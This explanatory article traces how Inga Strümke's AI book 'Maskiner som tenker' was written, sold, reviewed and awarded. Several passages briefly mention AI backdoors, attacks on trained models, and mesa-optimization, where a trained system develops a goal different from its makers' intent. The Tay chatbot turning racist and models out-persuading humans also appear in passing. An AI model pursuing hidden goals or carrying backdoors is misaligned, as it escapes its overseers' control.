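# The reception of Inga Strümke's "Maskiner som tenker": sales, prizes, reviews and translations

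## What is the book, and how did it come to be published in April 2023?

*Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think") is an introduction to artificial intelligence for general readers by the Norwegian physicist and AI researcher Inga Strümke. The Oslo publisher Kagge Forlag released it in April 2023 with the subtitle *Algoritmenes hemmeligheter og veien til kunstig intelligens* ("The secrets of the algorithms and the road to artificial intelligence"). It became a bestseller and won the nonfiction category of the Brage Prize, a Norwegian literary award. The Norwegian edition is 309 pages long, according to *Superkrefter til glede og besvær*, Erik Fosse's 2024 review in the journal *Michael*.

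Strümke was born in Gummersbach, Germany, in 1989, moved to Norway in 1994 and grew up in Narvik, in northern Norway. According to *Inga Strümke*, the author page of her German publisher, Rheinwerk Verlag, she studied theoretical physics to master's level in Trondheim, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), where she is now an associate professor. Her doctorate, in particle physics, is from the University of Bergen. Her 2019 thesis combined particle physics with machine learning. Since then she has worked mainly on explainable AI, which covers methods for finding out why a trained model gives the answers it does.

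This was her first book, but she had already written for the public. NTNU's publication list, *Inga Strumke*, includes more than a dozen popular science pieces for the weekly newspaper *Morgenbladet* in 2021 and 2022, on subjects from black holes to the Google engineer who believed a chatbot was conscious. Some of her earlier writing seems to have contributed to the book. She wrote about hidden backdoors in AI models for *Morgenbladet* in 2022, and one section of the book is titled "Through the Back Door". Another section is about the "social dilemma" of AI development, which was also the subject of an academic article she co-wrote in 2021.

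### The commission and the changed date

The 2024 German edition opens with two texts written for it. The first is a foreword (*Geleitwort*) by Hans Petter Dalen, who runs IBM's AI business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He recommends the book to users and company managers. The second is Strümke's preface, the main source for how the book came about. It is her own account, written when the book was already a success.

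Strümke recalls that Joakim Botten of Kagge sent her a short email in June 2022 asking whether she would like to write a book about artificial intelligence. He considered it a niche subject that might still interest some Norwegian readers. They planned to publish in autumn 2023, and she began writing for two or three hours every evening. *The Computational History and Foundation Behind Today's AI*, a later interview with her by ASUG, an association of business software users, adds that her editor was at first sceptical of her wish to reach readers at every level of knowledge. She held to it because, she said, AI affects all of society "and society consists of everybody".

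Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had a million users after five days. Journalists kept ringing Strümke, and within a month a group of Norwegian teachers had written to members of parliament about their worries. She remembers phoning Botten from a bus to tell him that the book had to come out in the spring. He talked to his colleagues and agreed to try to publish it half a year earlier than planned. He later admitted that he had not been sure she would manage it.

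She took December off from her job to write, ski and climb ice, and handed in the draft in January 2023. By her account, she missed only one day of writing in all those months, Christmas Eve, when she talked a friend into climbing a frozen waterfall far above her own level and spent the day getting them both down. Kagge changed a few sentences, edited the text and had illustrations made from her rough sketches. Advance sales of 500 copies persuaded the largest booksellers to place orders. Strümke presented the book at the public library in Trondheim in conversation with the science writer Eirik Newth, as recorded in Norsk Regnesentral's *Boklansering*.

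ChatGPT probably changed the book's contents a little as well as its publication date, since one section is titled "ChatGPT and Worried Teachers of Norwegian". But Strümke did about five of the seven months of drafting before ChatGPT was released. That may be why she wrote a general history and explanation of the field, with only part of one chapter on chatbots, rather than a guide to the new product.

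Accounts of the book's reception often refer to two Norwegian measures of success, both of which appear in an autumn 2023 press release from the publisher, Kagge Forlag, *Inga Strümke og Anne Sverdrup-Thygeson nominert til Brageprisen*. One is the dice score (*terningkast*). Many Norwegian newspapers sum up a review with a picture of a die, where one is the worst score and six the best. The newspaper *VG* introduced the custom for films in 1952, and it has since spread to books, restaurants and even municipal budgets. Publishers like to reprint high scores in advertisements, usually without the review's reservations.

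The other is Boklista, the weekly national bestseller list. The booksellers' association, Bokhandlerforeningen, reports on it each year, for example in its *Årsmelding 2024*. Most Norwegian bookshops belong to the association, including the two big chains and the online shops, and it had 462 members at the end of 2024. Boklista ranks books by their sales that week relative to other books, so a position on the list doesn't show how many copies a book sold.

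### The prologue

Strümke opens the book with the death of Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Arizona in 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the computer made a mistake, but she was looking down and did not touch the steering wheel until less than a second before the collision. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not responsible and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

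To judge whether that was fair, Strümke goes through what happened inside the computer. The car detected Herzberg but classed her with things it need not stop for, such as newspapers and plastic bags. Engineers call this a false negative. A computer outputs only a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as a person. If the number for "pedestrian" were 0.4, for example, the car would brake with a threshold of 0.3 but drive on with a threshold of 0.5. People also chose the data the system learned from. Strümke therefore finds "the computer got it wrong" too easy an explanation, because it leaves out the people who made these choices.

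She applies the same reasoning to discrimination. When a program treats groups unequally, she looks for the cause in the choices people made, or failed to make, when they collected the data. She still sees enormous room for self-driving cars to make traffic safer, pointing out that 1.2 million people die in traffic every year and that computers neither speed nor take drugs.

### Foxes, rabbits and knock-knock jokes

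The main text has eight chapters in three parts, on the past, present and future of the field. Rheinwerk Verlag's *Inhaltsverzeichnis*, the contents list of the English edition, lists the first three chapters as "A Carefully Selected History", "The Attempt to Make Machines Intelligent" and "The Hunt for Data". They cover, in order, a fraudulent chess automaton, Alan Turing, chess computers, neural networks and the data such networks need. The book then turns to image recognition, language models and image generators, before a chapter on work, ethics and law, one on how to attack a trained model, and a final one on the future.

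Her second chapter shows the method well. For decades most researchers believed the way to make a computer intelligent was to tell it exactly what to do, in symbols and rules. Strümke first demonstrates how far this can go, using the puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a fox, a rabbit and some carrots across a river, one at a time, without leaving the rabbit alone with either of the others. A program needs a name for each object, a list of who eats whom, a description of the boat, and the start and end positions. It can then find the answer by searching, and in that answer the rabbit makes an extra trip back. Strümke remarks that "XY4 eats QQ5" would have worked just as well as naming the rabbit and the carrots, because the words mean nothing to the machine.

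Then she builds a program that tells knock-knock jokes in sixteen lines of Python code. It has three jokes, which in the German edition open with the names Daisy, Maja and Luke. The program prints "Knock, knock", waits for the user to type something, and prints one of the names at random. A chain of if-statements checks the names in turn to find the matching punchline, which the program prints after the user's second reply. Strümke warns newcomers that their first thought may be "My God, how ugly!" and then explains the code line by line in ordinary language.

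The program never checks what the user types, so anyone can answer "Who's there?" with a pizza order and still get the punchline. Strümke writes that if she put the program on the internet, people would immediately try to trick it, and a programmer would have to foresee every wrong answer and write a response to it by hand. Her code includes an apology for an unknown joke, but that line can never run because the program only chooses from its own three names. The program illustrates the main weakness of what the field calls expert systems, which is that somebody must tell them what to do in every conceivable situation. Strümke also considers them safe, because they do not invent rules of their own, and she maintains that most AI systems in use are still of this kind.

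The following pages have the same mixture. Strümke talks to ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, about her own obsession with intelligent computers, and tires of it after three or four conversations. ELIZA looked for words such as "mother" and returned a stock question about the family, yet Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly confided in it. Strümke then turns to the "AI winters", the periods when money and researchers left the field after inflated promises. She also mentions a game in which players could use a stapler to shoot Clippy, the paper clip that pestered Microsoft Word users. She jokes that she never played it, mainly to avoid angering virtual assistants in case they ever return armed.

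Strümke is not sure why the book found so many readers. A friend in publishing told her the language is so informal that people do not notice they are concentrating on something dry and difficult, and she thinks this is a good explanation. She describes her way of communicating as almost cheeky.

### How much explanation, how much warning

*Maskiner som tenker* is mainly a work of explanation, judging by the page counts of the German edition, which are a rough measure. Its eight chapters fill about 240 pages, and the first five, on history, methods, data, images and language, take up about 60 per cent of them. Those five mostly explain, though they also contain warnings, for instance about skewed data and privacy. The chapter on work, ethics and law has 30 pages, or about an eighth. The chapter on attacks is the same length and, to judge from its section headings, largely technical, with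 some politics towards the end. These proportions understate how much Strümke wants from politicians.

Her longest example in the chapter on ethics is COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a new crime while awaiting trial. It rates risk from 1 to 10 using more than a hundred pieces of information, and defendants at level 5 or above mostly stay in custody. Ethnicity is not among the inputs. Even so, according to Strümke, the investigative newsroom ProPublica found in 2016 that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk, while white defendants more often got a low score and went on to offend. Other facts about a person can reveal ethnicity indirectly, and the historical records reflect discrimination in the society that produced them.

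One fair version of the program would be wrong equally often about both groups. That would require different thresholds, in Strümke's example level 5 for white defendants and level 7 for black defendants, and treating individuals differently because of their ethnicity is illegal. Another version would treat everybody with the same score alike, but its errors would fall more heavily on one group. No setting gives both kinds of fairness unless the two groups happen to look alike in the records. Strümke concludes that programmers can build either version but should not be the ones to choose between them.

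Because somebody must choose, she argues for regulation. She wants Norway to have an "algorithm authority", a name she admits is imprecise, to supervise advanced data-driven systems and settle doubtful cases the same way across the country. She cites Dutch auditors who examined nine algorithms in public use in 2022 and found that six fell short of the requirements. She also describes a ban on using sex to set insurance prices, after which the price gap between men and women grew, because a model can infer sex from other data, such as being 18 and having a 900cc Yamaha. In her view, the law was sound but unsuited to the conditions, like a summer jacket in winter.

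Strümke does not suspect Norwegian developers of bad intentions, and she expects clear rules to help them, just as traffic flows better with rules than without. Public bodies that fear making mistakes now avoid useful tools. Most of the lawyers she has talked to dislike the idea of a single authority because hardly any institution could master both classrooms and oil platforms. Programmers answer that the learning algorithms are the same in both places. Strümke thinks neither side is entirely right, so the practical objection remains. The chapter is also dated. It was written when there was no specific AI law "yet", but Dalen reports in the foreword that the European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024.

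The book gives much less space to long-term danger. The title of the final chapter, "Superintelligence and Other Speculations", signals some distance from the subject. Its sections on general intelligence, superintelligence and mesa-optimization (the possibility that a trained system develops a different goal from the one its makers trained it for) fill about 14 pages, or 6 per cent of the main text. Dalen praises Strümke for conveying the seriousness of the risks without describing a possible end of the world. But the Brage jury, quoted by Kagge Forlag, began its citation by asking whether the fourth industrial revolution will "improve us or exterminate us", though it went on to stress the lack of rules and the loss of autonomy to machines. The American publisher, SAP Press, says in its description of *Machines That Think* that the book covers risks "both ethical and existential".

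Strümke's public comments since then lean towards AI's present problems. A 2023 interview with her in *Svenska Dagbladet* had a headline calling Max Tegmark, a physicist known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, brilliant but wrongly focused. In 2024 she and the statistician Anders Løland asked in *Dagens Næringsliv* whether Silicon Valley talks about superintelligence to hide the problems AI already has. NTNU lists both pieces. But she does not dismiss the possibility of very capable machines. When ASUG asked how far AI would surpass people, she replied that it is safest to plan for machines being able to outperform us at every task, and that the important questions are whether they should and what happens if we let them.

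## How many copies did it sell, and which prizes did it win?

Strümke writes in her preface to the German edition that *Maskiner som tenker* sold about 60,000 copies before the end of 2023. Kagge had reported a total print run of 38,000 about two months before the end of that year. Rheinwerk later claimed more than 75,000 sales "across Europe" in its press release for the English edition of January 2026, Newswire's *Award-Winning European Bestseller Machines That Think by Inga Strümke Now Available in English*. All three had reason to prefer a high number, and they counted different things.

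| Date | Figure | What it measures | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2023 | 500 | Advance sales | Strümke |
| April to autumn 2023 | Over half a year on Boklista, 16 weeks at number one | Weekly rank in bookshops | Kagge Forlag |
| From April 2023 | 17 weeks in a row as the bestselling nonfiction book | Weekly rank | Strümke |
| Autumn 2023 | 38,000 | Copies printed | Kagge Forlag |
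| End of 2023 | About 60,000 | Copies sold | Strümke |
| January 2026 | More than 75,000 | Copies sold across Europe | Rheinwerk |

### Sixteen weeks or seventeen

The booksellers' association, Bokhandlerforeningen, compiles Boklista from its member shops' weekly sales reports. Its *Årsmelding 2023* explains that the list counts each ISBN separately, so the hardback and paperback of one book compete with each other. The list covers nonfiction, fiction and paperbacks. E-books and audiobooks belong to other groups in the trade's classification, which the publishers' association, Forleggerforeningen, sets out in full in its yearly statistics, *Bokmarkedet 2023* (2024). A place on Boklista therefore reflects only printed copies sold in bookshops.

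Kagge counted 16 weeks at number one and Strümke 17, both about four months. Strümke recalls that the book reached number one in its first week, in April, so 17 weeks in a row would have ended in August. Kagge wrote its press release in the autumn, so its lower count can't be explained by the run still being under way. Perhaps only one of them counted the incomplete week of publication, or Strümke misremembered by a week.

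Those four months fell in spring and summer. Bookshops' busiest week of 2023 was week 51, just before Christmas, so it probably takes far fewer sales to lead the list in June than in December. Still, the weeks at number one are good evidence that the book outsold its rivals for a long time.

### From 38,000 printed to 60,000 sold

Kagge published its print figure around the end of October, on the day the Brage Prize nominations came out. For the figure of 60,000 printed copies sold to be right, Kagge must have printed at least 22,000 more in the last two months of the year and sold nearly all of them. That is a lot, but the book won the Brage Prize in November, and the Christmas trade followed.

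Digital editions could close part of the gap. E-books and audiobooks brought in 11 per cent of the revenue that members of the publishers' association earned from Norwegian nonfiction for adults in 2023. If the same share applied to copies of Strümke's book, about 6,600 of the 60,000 would be digital, and Kagge would still have needed to print some 15,000 more. She may also have been repeating a print-run figure, which people in publishing often quote as if it were sales.

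Statistics from Bokhandlerforeningen, the booksellers' association, allow a partial check of the sales figure. Only nine titles sold more than 20,000 copies in Norwegian bookshops in 2023, compared with 41 in 2015. The association also states that Norwegians buy three out of four books in bookshops. If that held for *Maskiner som tenker*, 60,000 sales would include about 45,000 in bookshops, more than enough to place it among the nine.

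It might even have been among the year's top five. The association says that year's five bestselling books were by a debut author, a veteran, a nonfiction author and two foreign heavyweights. The nonfiction author could be Strümke, but Nadia Ansar, whose memoir *Min skam* ("My Shame") also came out in 2023, fits the description just as well. The fifth bestselling book was Oliver Lovrenski's first novel, *Da vi var yngre* ("When We Were Younger"). Its publisher, quoted in Litteratur- og medieleksikon, put its print run for the year at 63,000. A nonfiction book with 60,000 sales would have been close to that.

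Strümke is not on the booksellers' association's list of the ten bestselling authors of 2023, which is reproduced in Grand Agency's *Fjell 10th most sold author in Norway*. Her absence is weak evidence of how her book sold, because the list combines the sales of all an author's books. That favours authors with many titles, such as Jørn Lier Horst, who is in first place. Lovrenski is not on the list either.

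Booksellers' statistics leave out some sales. Forleggerforeningen estimates that bookshops took 2.27 billion of the 5.65 billion kroner that Norwegians spent on books in 2023, or 40 per cent. The rest went through library suppliers, streaming services, supermarkets, kiosks, book clubs and direct sales from publishers. The total includes schoolbooks, so the bookshops' share is higher for a book like "Maskiner som tenker". If an employer ordered copies directly from Kagge, they would have added to Strümke's total sales without affecting the book's position on Boklista.

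This makes the figure of 60,000 believable but unconfirmed. The print run of 38,000 is firmer because Kagge knew how many copies it had ordered from the printers, but it is only an upper limit on printed sales up to that date. Even much lower sales would have been exceptional. The hundred bestselling titles of 2023 made up about 17 per cent of the 7.4 million paper books that bookshops sold, an average of roughly 12,600 copies each. Kagge advertised that it had printed 17,000 copies of another of its successes that autumn, Anne Sverdrup-Thygeson's *Skogen* ("The Forest").

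Rheinwerk's figure of more than 75,000 copies is harder to interpret. If Norway accounted for 60,000 by the end of 2023, only about 15,000 are left for two more years of Norwegian sales and all other European editions. Those sales may have been modest, Rheinwerk may have used an old or cautious total, or Strümke's 60,000 may be too high. Rheinwerk also calls the book Norway's "bestselling nonfiction title" without naming a period. The book led the weekly list for months, but that doesn't make it the bestselling nonfiction book of the year.

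### Did one Norwegian in a hundred read it?

Strümke suggests that at least 1 per cent of Norwegians had read the book by the end of 2023, based on her figure of 60,000 copies and a population of around 5 million. These figures give 1.2 per cent. Norway had about 5.5 million inhabitants by then, which lowers the share to 1.1 per cent. With 38,000 copies instead of 60,000, it would be 0.7 per cent.

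This counts each copy as one reader. To reach 1 per cent of 5.5 million people, the book needed 55,000 readers, or about 92 for every 100 copies. Many people never open the books they buy, and a much-discussed bestseller is an easy gift to choose for someone who did not ask for it.

But one copy can also have several readers. Strümke writes that all the libraries had long waiting lists, and a library that lends a book for four weeks can get a single copy to about nine people between April and New Year. Borrowing is common in Norway, where 32 per cent of people borrow books in a year and 71 per cent buy them, according to a 2022 reading survey that the booksellers cite. If a third of the 60,000 copies went unread and the other 40,000 had an average of one and a half readers each, the book had 60,000 readers. If those 40,000 copies had only one reader each, the share of the population falls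 to 0.7 per cent. One per cent is therefore a reasonable guess, but there isn't enough evidence to say "at least".

Strümke seems to care more about who the readers were. One of her master's students told her that their grandparents, aged about 80, were having impressive discussions about artificial intelligence, and she writes that this nearly made her cry. She thinks the book may be the greatest contribution she will ever make to her country.

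She also reports that all 169 members of the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, received the book as a summer gift. She does not say who gave it. A gift from Kagge would have been marketing, while one from a trade association or a union would have been closer to lobbying. The gift also does not show that the members read the book. The copies were only about 0.3 per cent of her total, but they went to the people who could set up the algorithm authority she was asking for.

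### The Brage Prize

The Norwegian Book Prize foundation has awarded the Brage Prize, named after the Norse god of poetry, every autumn since 1992, according to NORLA (2023), which promotes Norwegian literature abroad. Any Norwegian publisher may enter books. The online bookshop Adlibris says that a jury nominates four to six titles in each category, and a separate electorate then assesses them. Each winner receives 75,000 kroner and a statuette by the artist Børre Larsen.

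In 2023 the jury nominated four books for the adult nonfiction prize, two of them published by Kagge. The nominees included Strümke, for her first book, and Sverdrup-Thygeson, a professor of conservation ecology, for her sixth. NORLA confirms that Strümke won. The fiction prize went to Frode Grytten for *Den dagen Nils Vik døde* ("The Day That Nils Vik Died").

The jury wrote its statement when it nominated *Maskiner som tenker*, so it gives the reasons for shortlisting the book, not the electorate's reasons for preferring it to the other three. About half of the statement is about the book as popular science. The jury found it easy to understand and written "with a twinkle in the eye". It liked the examples of how the technology works and how Strümke connects statistics and mathematical principles with moral philosophy. It also thought she was unpretentious about the ethical problems of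 analysing citizens' behaviour, and impressively balanced.

The other half is about politics. The jury called the book a warning to the authorities about "missing regulation and administration". It wrote that national authorities must take charge of the rules if people are to keep control of the machines and the technology is to develop in line with "our Western values". It also cited growing autocracies, war and conflict, and said the dangers of leaving the technology to commercial companies were incalculable.

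This is a fair reading of the chapter on work, ethics and law, but the jury gave the warning far more weight than the chapter's share of the book would suggest. The jury also sounds more alarmed than Strümke, who presents rules in that chapter largely as a practical help to developers. She comes closer to the jury's view in her 2024 preface, where she writes that AI should develop according to European values and not the commercial interests of other parts of the world.

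*Maskiner som tenker* was not among the ten finalists for the 2023 Booksellers' Prize (Bokhandlerprisen), although bookshops all over Norway had been selling it in large numbers since April. Staff at those shops vote for the prize. In 2023 they voted for more than 150 titles in the first round, and the ten with the most votes went on to the final, which Lovrenski won. Kagge's press release has a heading about a nomination for the prize that is easy to misread as Strümke's, but it refers to *Skogen*, which was one of the ten.

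### Prizes for science communication

Strümke has received at least two other awards, both for her communication work in general. One is the Research Council of Norway's prize for excellence in science communication. Rheinwerk's note about the author, carried by Newswire, lists the prize without a year, so it is unclear from the note whether she won it before or after the book made her famous.

The other prize is Akademikerprisen, from Akademikerne, a Norwegian confederation of unions for people with higher education. It goes to people who have distinguished themselves in research, communicating knowledge or defending academic freedom. *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen* (Rognsvåg, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that Strümke would receive it, along with 200,000 kroner and a sculpture by Nico Widerberg. The money is well over twice that of a Brage Prize. Sverdrup-Thygeson also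 won Akademikerprisen in an earlier year.

The jury cited the need for free and independent research and communication about AI when the technology is far ahead of regulation and commercial companies have enormous resources. The jury's leader, Håkon Skard, credited Strümke with moving the debate from the industry's hype and the public's fear towards critical understanding. *Maskiner som tenker* does not appear in the jury's reasons as Rognsvåg reports them. The book must have helped make Strümke the public figure the jury was honouring, but Akademikerprisen is not one of the book's own awards.

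Strümke was glad that researchers no longer have to give up academic credibility to speak to the public. She pointed out that most leading research in the field now takes place behind closed doors, so outsiders learn what the companies choose to tell them, or what former employees reveal when they warn of an existential threat. She concluded that independent researchers have to supply knowledge free from the control of people who profit from the technology.

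She accepted the prize in person on 22 October, and Akademikerne published her speech. She told the audience that she had never given one before and that, out of respect for them, she had not used ChatGPT to write it. She then said she had used Copilot, but took that back.

The rest was more serious. She argued that democracy has depended on some things taking a lot of time, skill or labour. Her example was persuasion, which used to take a lot of human work and which she said language models now do better than humans. She repeated a favourite line, close to the argument of her prologue, that the frightening thing is not the technology but the system it operates in. But she also said it was probably only a matter of time before humans were no longer masters of the digital world, which goes further than her comments around the time of the book.

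The Brage jury had wanted national authorities to take control of the technology. Three years later Strümke told her audience that Norway has no influence on global AI development, though she did not rule out that it could. She wanted the country to set its own direction as well as protect itself. She also asked what would become of researchers like her if machines began to find entirely new knowledge, and whether knowledge is valuable because people can use it or only because somebody knows it.

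## What did reviewers praise, and what criticism did it draw?

Norwegian reviewers liked *Maskiner som tenker* very much, mainly because they could follow it. Published criticism of the book itself is scarce. The closest is a complaint about the idea in the title, that machines think, made by people writing about the AI debate in general. A sharper dispute, in August 2026, was about something Strümke said on stage three years after the book came out.

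Nearly all the newspaper verdicts come from lines her publishers chose to promote the book. Kagge Forlag quoted five critics in its autumn 2023 press release. Rheinwerk Publishing, the American branch of her German publisher, used other lines in translation for the English edition and added a sixth critic, from the public broadcaster NRK. Only Erik Fosse's review in the medical journal *Michael* does not come from the publishers' selections.

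| Reviewer | Outlet | Dice score | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fartein Horgar | Adresseavisen | 6 | Easy to read and thorough, on a subject of general interest |
| Oda Faremo Lindholm | VG | 5 | Exactly right for its moment, with a view of the future both "magical and scary" |
| Andreas Wiese | Dagbladet | 5 | Explains AI from the ground up, engagingly and without cheap simplification |
| Varg Lukas Folkman | Dagens Næringsliv | – | Brilliant, and answers what readers don't dare to ask |
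| Erle Marie Sørheim | Aftenposten | – | One of the best books available and a possible international bestseller |
| Jonas Hansen Meyer | NRK | – | Relaxed about complicated technology, entertaining and educational |
| Erik Fosse | Michael | – | Easy to follow, useful to health workers and the general public |

The only six came from Adresseavisen, the newspaper of Trondheim, where Strümke works.

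### Clear, and well timed

Wiese gave the most specific compliment, writing that Strümke avoids the kind of simplification "the rest of us" may resort to. This is high praise from a journalist, since it means she explains AI better than people like him do, but it doesn't show that he checked her explanations against the research. None of the lines from the other newspapers contain a check of a technical claim either.

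Lindholm thought Strümke had captured the spirit of the times exactly. ChatGPT was then about five months old, and many people were hearing about language models every day without knowing what one was. Folkman's remark about questions people don't dare to ask fits that situation too. Some of this praise is due to the decision to publish the book half a year early.

Humour comes up less often than one might expect, given that the book contains a program for knock-knock jokes. Meyer found the book entertaining and the Brage jury noted the author's playfulness, but the lines from the five newspapers don't mention jokes, perhaps because Kagge thought authority would sell better.

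The critics' quoted remarks about risk are short and general. Wiese recommended the book to anyone who wants to understand "the challenges presented by artificial intelligence", and Lindholm was a little frightened but seems to have enjoyed it. Neither names a particular danger in these lines. No quoted critic mentions the algorithm authority that Strümke wants for Norway. The full reviews may have discussed it, since a publisher is unlikely to advertise a book with a sentence about a supervisory body. The Brage jury, whose statement Kagge printed in full, wrote far more about politics.

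Fosse gave more weight to the dangers. A surgeon and professor emeritus at the University of Oslo, he reviewed Strümke's book together with *Kunstig intelligens redder liv* ("Artificial Intelligence Saves Lives"), a 2023 book by the doctor Ishita Barua. He begins with a meeting about the future of medicine where the moderator announced a debate for and against AI. Fosse replied that they might as well be for or against the tide.

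Fosse credits Strümke with describing the history and the "physiology" of AI, and thinks readers who know how it is built can more easily see what it can and cannot do. He sees the two books overlap on image recognition. Strümke explains how it works, and Barua shows how doctors use it to find and assess polyps in the bowel, the subject of her doctorate. The dangers he mentions include competition from AI for writers, composers, painters and actors, and the risk that seemingly trivial data can expose people to manipulation. He cites the EU's data protection regulation as a response, but does not discuss Strümke's proposals for new rules. He has no objections to either book.

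In his review, Fosse wrongly defines generative AI as a machine that learns continuously from the answers it picks up. He recalls chatbots that were supposed to imitate young girls and turned into "racist monsters" within hours, and he calls this the risk of generative AI. He is probably thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day. "Generative" means that a system produces new text, images or sound, whether or not it goes on learning from its users. The model behind a service like ChatGPT normally stays fixed between updates by its developers, although it can use what a person wrote earlier in the same conversation. Fosse does not attribute his definition to Strümke or Barua.

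### Were all the reviews positive?

In her preface to the German edition, Strümke writes that Norway's main broadcaster reviewed the book on the morning news on the first day, that every big newspaper had reviewed it within a week, and that all the reviews were positive. The sales text for the Swedish edition, *Maskiner som tänker* (2023), also claims that critics were "unison".

All seven reviewers in the table were favourable, and the three known dice scores average 5.3. Lindholm and Wiese each gave a five, which is a very good score but implies some reservation. If they explained their reservations, Kagge had no reason to print them. Kagge gives no score for Folkman or Sørheim. It would surely have advertised a six, so their newspapers probably didn't give one.

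The same press release is slight evidence that the coverage was less complete than Strümke remembers. Kagge also used it to promote *Skogen*, Sverdrup-Thygeson's book about forests, and quoted praise for that book from Stavanger Aftenblad and Klassekampen, but it quoted neither newspaper on Strümke. They may not have reviewed her book, or may have written something less useful to a publisher. But Kagge may also have left out some good reviews, since it introduced its quotations only as examples from "a number of good reviews".

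Rheinwerk's excerpts from reviews include Dalen's opinion that this is one of the year's most important and relevant books. That line comes from the foreword he wrote for the German edition rather than a review, and forewords are usually favourable.

The Norwegian periodical Ny Tid discussed the book from a more cultural angle after it won the Brage Prize. The article's introduction says that science fiction once helped people see their own times, "but now we are sci-fi", and calls computer screens icons of the age. The introduction mentions Strümke's prize but does not assess her book.

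Strümke is probably right if she means that every critic in a large newspaper recommended the book, but those favourable reviews could still contain reservations.

### "Machines do not think; they compute"

Bjørnar Tessem, a professor at the University of Bergen, objected most bluntly to talk of thinking machines, in an op-ed in Dagens Næringsliv, the newspaper in which Folkman had praised Strümke. According to the university's English summary, *Bjørnar Tessem in Dagens Næringsliv*, he found it unfortunate that serious researchers portray AI as human-like and credit it with good and bad human qualities. ChatGPT impressed him, but he described it as a computational model that depends on powerful computers and vast amounts of language data, and that produces text in an entirely different way from people. "Machines do not think; they compute", he wrote, and he believed the metaphor adds to unwarranted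 concerns.

The op-ed is probably from October 2023, the oldest month listed in the University of Bergen's *News archive for AI at Infomedia*. By then "Maskiner som tenker" ("Machines That Think"), written by a serious researcher, had been on the bestseller list for about half a year, so Tessem may have had it in mind. But the university's summary does not mention Strümke, and his description fitted many other people that year.

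*Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* ("The importance of precision in the AI debate"), published in September 2026 on a teaching blog at Nord University in northern Norway, makes the same objection to "understands", "thinks" and "wants". It also criticizes the term AI itself, which people use for spell checkers, spam filters, electricity price forecasts, chatbots and visions of machines with general intelligence. It argues that using one word for all of these hides differences in risk and leads politicians and schools to make worse decisions.

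Strümke's best defence is the book's text. She uses both her prologue and her fox-and-rabbit program to make the point that words mean nothing to a computer, so she and Tessem seem to agree on how the machines work. She also distinguishes systems that follow rules people wrote from systems that learn from data, the kind of precision Nord universitet asks for. The title can be read as echoing Alan Turing's question of whether machines can think, and Turing appears in her first chapter. Rheinwerk puts "think" in quotation marks in its description of the English edition, though not in the title.

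Still, far more people see a title than read a prologue. Even the Brage jury, which had read the book, ended its statement by saying that people must know how the machines think in order to act. The jury may only have been playing on the title, but it used "think" without reservation, which is the habit Tessem was worried about.

Tessem's own argument has a gap, though, because a machine that works differently from a brain might still be thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He would need to define thinking to rule that out, and the lines his university quotes contain no definition. His complaint about needless worry doesn't depend on one, because the word misleads people if it makes them expect human motives in a chatbot.

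### Simplification and alarm

None of the known reviews points out a technical error, but the prologue oversimplifies at least one event. In Strümke's account of the Uber crash, the car simply put Elaine Herzberg in the wrong category. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, reported in 2019 that the software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and that each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

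General readers can grasp a number and a threshold much more easily than a series of faulty predictions. The investigators' longer account also supports her larger point, because somebody had decided, or forgotten to decide, what the car should expect pedestrians to do. Saying "the computer got it wrong" hides that in either version.

Reviewers have said even less about what the book leaves out. Fosse comes closest when he discusses Strümke's book alongside Barua's, which goes much further into medicine, but he treats the two as complementary and does not fault Strümke for the difference.

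Tessem came closest to saying that a book like Strümke's is too alarming, in a remark about unwarranted concerns. The remark fits the book's title better than its contents, which are mostly explanation.

No one in Norway seems to have publicly made the opposite criticism, that Strümke was not alarmed enough, although there is a case for it. A reader who thinks losing control of AI is the greatest danger could fairly say that she gives superintelligence too few pages. Strümke could answer that the failures she describes at length had already hurt people, and that readers need to understand those failures before they can judge a danger nobody has seen. This answer was stronger in early 2023 than it is now, and Strümke herself sounded less sure of human control in the prize speech that Akademikerne published in October 2026.

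### The argument in Arendal

Some criticism of Strümke has little to do with her book. In a debate on AI in August 2026, she disagreed with John Markus Lervik, the founder of the software company Cognite. The financial company Storebrand arranged the debate at Arendalsuka, a yearly political festival on Norway's south coast. Ruud (2026) recounts the exchange in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver* ("Strümke is right about the language model, but exaggerates"). Lasse Ruud runs the company PowerAI, so he has an interest in businesses using more AI. He also has more than 15 years of experience with systems for searching company data.

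Strümke and Lervik were arguing about the word "probabilistic". A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software around it usually picks partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different wording and sometimes a different conclusion. Strümke said that a system built on such a model remains probabilistic, and Lervik disagreed. He later explained that the model can do the orchestration, meaning it chooses which programs and sources to use, while the answers come from the company's own controlled data.

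Ruud thinks Strümke was describing the model and Lervik the system around it. He gives the example of an employee who asks how much customer Hansen owes right now. The language model should interpret the question and start a controlled lookup in the accounting system rather than make up a figure. If that system returns 143,762 kroner, the model must give the employee that figure, however it phrases the answer.

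This is a sensible design, and it removes the worst kind of error, an invented balance. But the model still has to choose the right lookup. The company may have two customers called Hansen, and "owes" could mean overdue invoices or everything not yet paid. If the model picks the wrong Hansen, the accounting system will return the correct balance for the wrong customer. If that happened once in 500 lookups, a company with 1,000 lookups a day would get two wrong balances daily.

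Programmers can reduce the error rate by making the system ask for a customer number, show the invoices beside the total, and insert the figure directly so that the model never has to copy it. The system may well then be more reliable than a tired employee, but it would still contain a model whose choices affect the answer, so Strümke's statement is literally true. Even if the model always chose the most likely word, it could make the same mistake every time.

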